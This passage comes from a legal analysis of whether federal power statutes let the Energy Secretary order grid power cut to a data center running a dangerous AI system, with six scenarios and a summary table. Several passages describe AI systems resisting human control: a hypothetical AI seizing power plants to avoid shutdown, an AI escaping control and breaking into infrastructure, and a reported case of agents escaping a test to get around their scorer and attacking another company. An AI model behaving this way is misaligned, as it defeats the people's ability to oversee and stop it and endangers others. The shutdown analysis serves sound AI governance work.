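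It is less clear whether section 313 covers orders under section 215A, because section 215A gives its power to "the Secretary" rather than "the Commission". If section 313 doesn't apply, the owner could probably sue in a federal trial court without first requesting a rehearing, which would be faster.

### Sixteen months for a 90-day order

The first Campbell order shows how long the process takes. The dates below come mostly from the brief Earthjustice published and the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

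| Step | Date | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Wright issues the order | May 23, 2025 | 0 |
| Challengers petition the D.C. Circuit | July 24–25, 2025 | 62–63 |
| The department gives notice that the rehearing requests have failed | July 28, 2025 | 66 |
| The order expires | August 21, 2025 | 90 |
| The department answers the challengers' arguments | September 8, 2025 | 108 |
| The government files its brief | March 17, 2026 | 298 |
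| The court hears argument | May 15, 2026 | 357 |
| The court rules | September 11, 2026 | 476 |

The department took longer to answer the objections to the second Campbell order. It did so on January 21, 2026, about two months after the order had expired.

A three-day order, like the one PJM received in May 2026, would expire before a court could review it. Even if the data center's lawyers requested a rehearing within an hour, the department could stay silent for 30 days, and the order would have been over for nearly four weeks before they could petition a court. A 15-day order under section 215A would end halfway through the same wait, if section 313 applies to it at all. The President would have to renew it twice for it to be in force on day 31.

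Lawyers opposing a shutdown order could ask the court of appeals to step in early under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts protect their ability to decide a case that will reach them later. Judges rarely grant this relief, but an order that would expire before anyone could challenge it is a fairly good candidate.

Once an order has expired, a court may refuse to hear a challenge to it. The D.C. Circuit heard the Campbell case because the department was likely to repeat the order. But the same court found the dispute moot in *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC* (2021), where a federal inspector had closed part of a mine for an investigation and let work resume after a few hours. It still vacated the closure order.

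A one-time shutdown order could easily end up like the mine order. If officials used the three days to remove the computers, the owner would struggle to show that it expected a second order. Repeated short orders against the same site would look more like Campbell.

The utility may also have little reason to challenge a shutdown order. Consumers Energy kept Campbell available and, according to the D.C. Circuit, joined the court case to protect its right to recover its costs. A utility told to open a breaker can do it in minutes, and refusing would risk penalties. So a utility may well obey an unlawful shutdown order, and the order may expire, before any court rules on it.

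A court could review an open-ended order while it was still in force. But at the pace of the Campbell case, the data center would be without grid power for more than a year unless it won a stay.

### How much a court defers

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, summarizes the decision as barring courts from deferring to an agency's reading simply because a statute is ambiguous. Courts must now find the best reading themselves. Judge Pillard used the same language in the Campbell ruling, which depends on how section 202(c) is "best read".

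*Loper Bright* has made agencies easier to challenge, but Walker and Corcoran (2026), in *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright*, note that it "also contained key caveats". The most relevant here is that when a statute gives an agency discretion, a court must determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. In a passage quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit likewise described fully independent review as the rule where nothing suggests that a provision "delegates discretionary authority".

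Section 202(c) gives the Secretary two kinds of discretion. The Secretary may act "whenever" the Secretary "determines that an emergency exists", which leaves room to judge facts, such as how tight supply will be on Monday evening. Under section 313, a court must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The Secretary may also choose among the measures the section lists, "as in its judgment will best meet the emergency".

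Neither phrase lets the Secretary decide what the statute's words mean. Suppose a school tells its nurse to act "whenever the nurse determines that a child has a fever" and to give "such medicine from the cabinet as in her judgment is best". Nobody should second-guess her reading of the thermometer or her choice of syrup over tablets, but these instructions don't allow her to count bad grades as a fever.

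The government sees much more discretion in these phrases. *The President and the Power Grid* reports that in the Campbell litigation the government relied repeatedly on the "broad discretion" it found in the section. Its favorite precedent, the 1979 wheat futures case, also helps it because the Board of Trade asked for an injunction against an emergency order and lost.

According to the Climate Litigation Database, the D.C. Circuit objected that the Campbell order rested on "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall", without specifics about how severe it might be, when and where it might happen or how likely it was. A Secretary who cited a shortage to justify disconnecting a data center would need those specifics. The Secretary should be able to supply them easily in a real heat wave, but would find it very hard on a grid with ample reserves.

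A court should not defer to the department on whether "require delivery" can mean "forbid delivery," because that question is about the limits of the department's power. Notice & Comment similarly doubted that courts can still defer to the Securities and Exchange Commission's view that it has the authority to cap fees.

Under *Loper Bright*, courts may still give some weight to an agency's interpretation, especially one that dates from around the time of the statute and has stayed the same. That probably helps the data center more than the government. The 1981 definition of an emergency came too late to show what Congress meant in 1935, but it has been in force for 45 years and requires a lack of electricity. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, the department was also unsure of its authority during the first Trump administration, when it considered using section 202(c) to keep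 coal and nuclear plants open.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that another emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the President "regulate" imports during certain emergencies. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the act.

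The justices considered whether the statute's words covered what the President had done, and did not decide whether the emergencies were genuine. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. Lawyers for a data center challenging a shutdown order would want a court to read the word "require" just as carefully.

The 1977 act would also help them because it lists powers to "direct and compel" as well as to "prevent or prohibit", so Congress knew how to grant both kinds of power in an emergency statute. Section 202(c) grants only the first kind. This is modest evidence, since the two laws are 42 years apart, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "require".

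Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion in *Learning Resources* that relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a power of great economic or political significance. The three liberal justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and the other three justices dissented. *The President and the Power Grid* therefore overstates the agreement on the Court when it takes the case to have confirmed that emergency statutes are not immune from the doctrine.

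A challenger therefore can't count on the major questions doctrine, and a single order against a single data center may not be "major". The challenger would answer that the government was claiming a power to cut off any customer in the country for any danger. Barrett also wrote in a 2023 student loan case that it is a telltale sign of overreach when an agency "regulates outside its wheelhouse". The government could reply that the Department of Energy's national laboratories have extensive computing expertise, but that expertise doesn't give the department authority to regulate computers.

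### Pretext and mixed motives

Suppose a heat wave strains PJM's grid, and the Secretary orders a utility to disconnect one data center, citing the shortage. Internal emails later show that officials' real aim was to stop an AI system there.

The leading case on false reasons is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for an agency to request it, and that he had asked the Attorney General himself. The Supreme Court agreed that he had the legal power to ask about citizenship. But a 5–4 majority found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The administration soon dropped the question.

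Roberts also wrote in the same opinion that a court may not reject an agency's stated reasons simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones. If a real shortage justifies the order, the Secretary's additional wish to stop the AI system doesn't make the order unlawful.

So a court would have to ask whether the shortage explains what the Secretary did. Taking a very large load off the grid for the three hottest hours of the day makes sense in a shortage, even if officials had another reason to pick that site. An order that continued after the heat wave ended would be harder to explain. To stop the computers, the government would also need to ban the site from running its backup generators, and that ban would be the hardest to explain as a response to a shortage.

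The Secretary could avoid the charge of pretext by openly citing the AI system, but then the order would have to be lawful as a response to an outside threat. Government lawyers could not switch reasons later, because under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) a court judges an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

Pretext is difficult to prove. Courts normally look only at the record the agency compiled, and they require a strong showing of bad faith before they let challengers question officials or search their emails. Some of the evidence about a dangerous AI system might also be classified. Challenging an order under section 215A would be harder still, because the President makes the emergency finding and courts don't review presidential decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act.

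The coal plant orders have already drawn accusations of bad faith. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge New DOE Order* (2026) refers to "the pretense of a fabricated energy emergency". Wright had said at a White House event that January that he planned to use section 202(c) to prevent as many coal plant retirements as possible over the next three years, which sounds more like a policy than a response to a particular emergency. But the D.C. Circuit could rule against the department on the meaning of the statute without accusing anyone of bad faith, and judges in a shutdown case would probably prefer to do the same.

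### Stays in a crisis

A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how a stay would affect others, and the public interest. The Michigan Attorney General relied on similar factors when she asked the department to stay the fifth Campbell order in 2026.

On a healthy grid, the data center would do well on the first factor. The second is less certain, because courts often treat lost revenue as harm that money can repair later, unless the business might not survive or has no way to recover the loss. The government would put most of its effort into the public interest factor. It would argue, perhaps in a sealed filing, that restoring power could let a dangerous AI system do damage that no later ruling could undo. Few judges would want to reject that argument with only a few hours to decide and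 no expertise in AI.

A court would have precedent for declining to block a shutdown order. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had put on the Navy's use of sonar in training. It relied on the Navy's need for realistic exercises and did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law.

The litigation over the federal eviction moratorium during the COVID-19 pandemic is closer in one respect, because it also involved an agency relying on an old emergency power. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the moratorium in place by one vote. Justice Kavanaugh thought it was unlawful but voted to leave it in place because it was due to end in a few weeks. The government then issued a new moratorium, which the Court blocked in August. A three-day shutdown order could similarly survive because it would soon expire, even if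 most of the judges thought it illegal. They would probably be less willing to leave it in place by the third or fourth renewal.

The government's claim of urgency should count for much less in the final ruling. The danger may affect what the Secretary could reasonably believe about the facts, but it doesn't change what "emergency" or "require" means. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, an appeals court let him keep them during the case. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the seizure, while the war was still going on. The emergency tariffs followed a similar course. A trade court ruled against them in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them for almost nine months while it appealed.

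Even a final ruling against the order may not restore power at once. In the Campbell case, the government asked the judges to leave the order in place while the department gathered more facts if they found no emergency on the existing record. Notice & Comment pointed out that this was odd because the order had already expired. If a shutdown order were still in force, granting such a request would keep the power off. A court might agree if the Secretary had only explained the shortage badly, but it would have much less reason to if the statute gave the Secretary no power to issue the order, because more facts can't fix that.

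## Applying both statutes to dangerous AI hardware

Suppose a company runs a 300-megawatt data center in northern Virginia, and the federal government judges the AI system there dangerous. Three hundred megawatts could run about 230,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The site draws power from a 230,000-volt line owned by a private utility in PJM's region, and its backup generators can carry the whole site. The company cannot or will not shut the system down, so officials ask the Secretary of Energy to have the power cut off.

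Whether the Secretary may order power cut to this site depends on facts that vary across the six cases below. No court has applied either statute to an AI system. The D.C. Circuit has held that a 202(c) emergency requires a risk of harm from inadequate electricity supply, and section 215A lists its own triggers. The conclusions below are inferences from those texts, and a judge could reasonably disagree with some of them.

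### Published proposals to cut the power

People who study AI emergencies have proposed cutting power before, but mostly as an engineering or planning measure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system confined to data centers as fairly simple. For one that has spread to personal computers, it suggests research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid. That passage covers the technical feasibility of such a shutdown, not who could lawfully order it.

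Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes of severity. Shutting down power infrastructure is in the most severe class, for cases where officials accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Denying an AI system its computing infrastructure, which is closer to the Virginia example, is one class lower. Gruetzemacher writes that preparing for such steps requires "national security-level authorization frameworks", a phrase that does not identify a law granting that authority.

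The question also came up in crisis exercises at RAND, a research organization, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Four groups of officials, former officials and analysts played the President's national security advisers during a huge cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They thought isolating possibly compromised data centers would make sense whoever had launched the attack. They also wanted a list of infrastructure to "unplug", mainly to protect it. But they were unsure how the government would carry out targeted shutdowns, and the report names no legal authority for cutting power.

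*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the most detailed legal treatment, lists the power supply as one of six places where someone could halt an AI agent. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none in force that covers the power supply. That doesn't rule out the Federal Power Act, which is a utility law and not an AI instrument. Still, Perez proposes new emergency legislation that would let an oversight agency order companies that control AI infrastructure to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Perez mentions computing providers, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools, but not electric utilities.

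The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 that Congress has not enacted, would fit the Virginia example better than either power statute. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down a system after a "covered incident", which includes the system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction and need not involve electricity. A company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But the order would bind only the AI company, so if the company had lost control of the system, the Secretary could not use the bill to make the utility open a breaker.

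The government has already stopped access to AI models by other means. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The directive worked because the company was willing and able to comply, a condition the Virginia example rules out.

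### What happens when a data center leaves the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic controls tried several times to restore the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid in response, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

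The data centers' own equipment, not the utility, had disconnected the load by switching to backup power, as its designers intended. When the voltage dips, batteries or a spinning flywheel immediately power the computers until the generators start. Some sites also count the dips and, after about three in a minute, switch to backup and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. Around 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

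NERC's review doesn't name the state, but PJM places the event in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, and Data Center Dynamics counts 60 data centers that dropped off the grid. The event is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop an AI system, because it was roughly like cutting off five sites the size of the one in the example, and backup systems were there to keep the computers running throughout.

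### A healthy grid and a danger elsewhere

In a pure outside-threat case, the AI system is helping a terrorist group design a biological weapon, but the site draws a steady 300 megawatts, PJM has plenty of power in reserve, and nobody is attacking the grid.

These facts trigger neither statute. Under section 202(c), the government would have to rely on "other causes", but the harm would come from a weapon, not from inadequate electricity supply. Section 215A would not apply because there would be no attack on the grid and no solar storm.

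Cutting power is also the wrong remedy under both statutes. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require delivery of electricity, so cutting power would mean using that authority to forbid delivery. Section 215A probably allows disconnections, but only to protect the grid.

A cutoff in this case would almost certainly be unlawful. If the Secretary ordered one anyway, the order would go to the utility, or to PJM to pass on. An order under section 202(c) might have no fixed end date, while one under section 215A would need renewing every 15 days. Under either section, the cutoff would fail because the backup generators would start and keep the computers running.

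The government's most ambitious reply is that a dangerous AI system would eventually threaten the grid. The system needs electricity, so if it resists human control, it has a reason to seize the power plants that supply it or to disable the people who could turn it off. It may act much faster than officials can. By the time anyone finds it in a utility's network, a blackout could be minutes away, and the President would have no time to sign a finding. On this view, the danger to the grid is already imminent because the government can't safely wait any longer to act.

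A recent incident gives some support to the claim about speed. In July 2026, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents. But the agents were trying to get around the automated scorer that graded them. The incident is evidence that an AI system can attack an outside company with little warning, but not that one will attack power plants.

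Under the Campbell test for section 202(c), the risk must be one that "calls for immediate action". The harm itself can be some way off if only early action would prevent it, which helps the government. But the court also faulted the department for relying on the mere possibility of a shortfall, and a general theory about what capable AI systems do cannot predict where, when or how badly supply would fall short. Section 215A is stricter about timing because the attack itself must be imminent.

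The argument would also turn nearly every national crisis into a grid emergency. A severe epidemic could keep power plant operators at home, and a banking collapse could leave utilities unable to buy fuel. If a danger counts as an imminent grid emergency because it might eventually disrupt the grid, the lists in both statutes exclude almost nothing.

Evidence about the particular system could support part of the argument. If investigators found stolen passwords for a utility's control network on the site's servers, the danger would no longer be an outside threat. The case is harder if the system has escaped its developer's control and is already breaking into other infrastructure to keep itself running, but a judge might well accept the President's finding of imminent danger. Without such evidence the argument is weak, and under section 202(c) it would establish only an emergency, not a power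 to forbid delivery.

### An attack on the grid's control networks

Section 215A best fits a case in which the AI system is breaking into the computers that control power plants and substations, or is about to. Control of several large plants would threaten the grid's reliability enough for the President to act, but access to a utility's billing records would not. If nobody had told the system to attack, the company could dispute whether the act was "malicious", though a court would probably side with the President if the system was trying to cause disruption.

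The Secretary could then order a cutoff if it would help protect the grid. The company's best objection is that the computers could continue the attack with backup power and a working internet connection, so a cutoff would not be "necessary" to protect the grid. The government could answer that generators have limited fuel and sometimes fail to start, so a cutoff would still improve the chance of stopping the attack. That is a fair answer if officials combine the cutoff with other measures, such as telling utilities to disconnect their control systems from the internet.

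The Secretary would most want to order the data center's owner to shut down the computers. That order would be lawful only if the owner is an "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A site that only consumes power probably isn't a "user" under the current text, but NERC has drafted rules that could help the government.

According to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the rules would register the owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts at 100,000 volts or more. The Virginia site is well above both thresholds. NERC's authority covers the users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, so registration would imply that a large data center belongs to one of those groups. The government could argue that the nearly identical phrase in section 215A also covers the data center. The company would reply that NERC cannot expand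 an emergency statute by changing its registration rules, and that section 215A requires a connection with *critical* infrastructure. The rules would still strengthen the government's case.

The order would last 15 days unless renewed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone subject to the order could ask the Secretary to end it by showing that the emergency was over and the required protective work was done. The same rules apply the Federal Power Act's rehearing procedures to these orders, so the company might face the same 30-day wait as under section 202(c). But a regulation can't by itself determine which court may hear the case.

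Section 202(c) is a weaker alternative to section 215A. An attack that could black out several states poses a risk of inadequate supply, and no single state could deal with it. But the Secretary would have to defend the cutoff as a step needed to keep electricity flowing to everyone else. The order would go to PJM and the utility and could last as long as the threat did.

Even a complete loss of power might not end the attack, because copies of the system could be running elsewhere. Perez points out that an outage stops only what is running at that location and may destroy the logs investigators need.

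A cutoff in this case is probably lawful under section 215A but doubtful under section 202(c). It is likely to stop the computers only if the owner must also obey the order.

### Demand that swings too sharply

In this version, the way the site uses power endangers the grid. Thousands of chips start and stop together, so demand jumps or collapses within seconds.

The 2024 event did little harm. Frequency and voltage rise when load disappears suddenly. Operators had to bring the voltage back down, but NERC found that neither had reached a dangerous level. According to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, NERC later said that the same incident involving a large cluster of very large data centers would create an unacceptable risk of cascading outages.

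A bigger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor came loose on a line in Dominion's territory and about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. The loss of roughly 3,000 megawatts raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 more to switch a minute later. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, as Wharton reports, and the customers were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

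The Virginia site draws a fifth of what the grid lost in 2024 and about 8 percent of what it lost in 2026. PJM handled both events, so a single site dropping off once would not be much of an emergency. The government would need evidence that the site's power draw was swinging repeatedly, or that its dropping off could cause neighboring sites to do the same, as the first wave did in 2026.

With that evidence, the Secretary could argue under section 202(c) that a cascade would leave people without power. The company would answer that PJM and the utility could handle the problem, and the D.C. Circuit expects the department to act only when those bodies are unable or unwilling to do so. The company could also say that the industry has known about the problem since 2024. NERC expects to set minimum standards in 2027 for how data centers ride through voltage dips, which makes the problem look like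 one for ordinary planning. But planning would not help if the site is about to trip nearby power plants and the utility hesitates to disconnect a large customer.

Section 215A does not cover swings in power demand caused by badly adjusted equipment. If the AI system varied its demand on purpose to knock out power plants, the government could call that a "direct physical attack" on the grid, though the phrase more naturally describes gunfire or explosives. If the system used the internet to coordinate swings at many sites, the provision for electronic attacks would fit better, provided the swings disrupted equipment essential to reliability.

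The Secretary could probably have the site isolated under section 202(c) if milder steps had failed. An order requiring the site to generate its own power would be closer to the statute's text and remove the swings from the grid just as well. The order would go to PJM and the utility and last until the company had fixed its equipment. It should let the site reduce its demand gradually, because dropping 300 megawatts at once is a small version of the event NERC is worried about.

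So a short disconnection is plausibly lawful under section 202(c), and lawful under section 215A only if the swings are deliberate and a court accepts that they are an attack. Disconnecting the site would protect the grid from its swings, but the computers would keep running on the generators, and the Secretary would have no reason under either statute to go further.

### A real shortage and a second motive

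A July heat wave leaves PJM short of power. Officials also want the AI system stopped, and they see an opportunity.

The shortage clearly satisfies section 202(c) but not section 215A, which does not cover hot weather. The Secretary could order power delivered to everyone in the affected area except the data center, or require the data center to run its generators. A direct order to disconnect the data center is less certain but defensible while somebody has to lose power. The officials' other motive would not invalidate the order if the shortage was actually the reason for it.

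The company would ask why the government had singled out this site among so many, and answering would take some work. The site's 300 megawatts are only about 5 percent of the reserve that PJM forecast for the peak on May 18, 2026. Figures that Dominion presented alongside Wharton's put the maximum load of the data centers in Loudoun County alone at about 4,250 megawatts. A good answer would have to involve the grid, such as an overload on a line that this site's demand makes worse. If the only reason is what the computers are doing, the order starts to look like a pretext.

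PJM and the utility would receive the order, which would last as long as the shortage, usually a few evenings. They might not use even that authority. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that, according to grid operators, the summer's heat waves had not yet forced them to use their backup generation orders.

A cutoff in these circumstances is probably lawful under section 202(c) and has a better legal basis than any other use of that section against the site. But it would not stop the AI system, because the generators would keep the computers running.

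### War

During a war, section 202(c) does not require a finding of emergency, but the order must still serve the war effort. That would be easy to show if the enemy had taken control of the data center, and hard if the AI system had nothing to do with the fighting.

The RAND exercises suggest that officials may not know who, if anyone, is behind a dangerous AI system. Smith and colleagues found that players favored very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A Secretary who could not tell who was behind the system might be tempted to argue that the country was at war with the system itself. But "war" ordinarily means armed conflict with a state or an organized force, and a court would probably hesitate to apply the word to an AI system.

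War changes when the Secretary can act under section 202(c), but not what the Secretary can order. If a shipyard needed the data center's 300 megawatts and the utility had none to spare, the Secretary could order delivery to the shipyard, and the data center would go without. If the utility had enough for both, cutting off the data center would again require the Secretary to forbid delivery outright. A government lawyer could argue that Congress would not have let the choice of a verb limit the Secretary in wartime, and judges might be receptive while the fighting lasted. But section 202(c) lists the same measures for war and peace.

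An enemy attack on the grid would satisfy section 215A, but war alone does not. The analysis of such an attack would be the same as for the attack on control networks, except that the malice would not be in doubt.

The utility would again receive the order, and the generators would keep the computers running. Under section 202(c), the order could last as long as the war, though it would need renewals if it conflicted with environmental law.

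Section 202(c) probably permits a wartime cutoff if power is short and the order serves the war effort, but probably not if power is plentiful. Officials might instead turn to the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the wartime provisions of the Communications Act.

### A site with its own generators

In most of these cases, the site's generators would keep the computers running after the cutoff, so suppose the Secretary orders the generators off as well. If the company obeyed, the computers would stop.

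Owning generators does not by itself create an emergency, and self-supply usually makes one harder to establish. A site running on its own power draws none from a region that is short of it, and once the site has disconnected, swings in its power use don't reach the grid. An attack over the internet is then the main way it could still endanger other people's electricity.

An order to turn the generators off is almost certainly unlawful under section 202(c), however long it lasts. The department would have to read a power to require generation as a power to forbid it. The company receiving the order also may not be an "entity" under the department's regulations. If a separate power company owned the generators, it would qualify as an entity, but the order would still depend on that reading of the statute.

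Section 215A offers more authority if the site is attacking the grid. "Emergency measures" could include switching off the generators that power the attack, for 15 days at a time. Again, it is unclear whether the owner is a "user". A site that normally buys power from the grid, and switched to backup generators only because the utility cut it off, at least has a continuing relationship with the high-voltage system. One could argue that section 215A permits an order against that owner, and the argument would be stronger if NERC's registration rules took effect.

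A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection uses no critical electric infrastructure. It falls outside even NERC's draft definition, which covers only sites supplied through equipment connected to the bulk-power system. The Secretary could order utilities to defend themselves against it but almost certainly could not order its owner to do anything. Cutting off its gas would require authority under another law, because both statutes deal with electricity.

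Sites like this may become more common. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how governments could detect and control AI hardware under an international agreement, warns that operators can hide by generating power off the grid, and that policies encouraging companies to bring their own generation may make off-grid power normal. An AI developer that went off the grid only to avoid waiting years for a connection would also be largely beyond the reach of these two statutes.

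### The six cases compared

In this table, "trigger" means the facts would justify an emergency order, and "cutoff" means the order could lawfully deprive the site of power. The entries repeat the inferences drawn above from the statutes and the Campbell ruling. The first five rows assume the site has full backup generation.

| Case | Section 202(c) | Section 215A | Who receives the order | How long it could last | Do the computers stop? |
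|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy grid, danger elsewhere | Trigger: no. Cutoff: no | Trigger: no. Cutoff: no | The utility, if the Secretary tried | No lawful order | No |
| Attack on control networks | Trigger: probably. Cutoff: doubtful | Trigger: probably. Cutoff: probably, if it helps protect the grid | The utility, and the site's owner if it is a "user" | 15 days, renewable, under 215A; as long as the threat under 202(c) | Only if the owner must also obey |
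| Swings in demand | Trigger: possibly. Cutoff: plausible if milder steps fail | Trigger: only if deliberate, and then uncertain. Cutoff: yes, if the trigger is met | PJM and the utility | Until the swings stop; 15 days at a time under 215A | No |
| Heat wave and a second motive | Trigger: yes. Cutoff: probably, while power is short | Trigger: no. Cutoff: no | PJM and the utility | As long as the shortage | No |
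| War | Trigger: yes, if the order serves the war effort. Cutoff: probably only if power is short | Trigger: only if the enemy attacks the grid. Cutoff: then probably | The utility | As long as the war under 202(c); 15 days at a time under 215A | No |
| Order to turn off the site's own generators | Trigger: depends on the other facts. Cutoff: almost certainly not | Trigger: only for an attack on the grid. Cutoff: arguable if the site uses the grid, almost certainly not if it has no connection | The site's owner | 15 days, renewable, under 215A | Yes, if the owner obeys |
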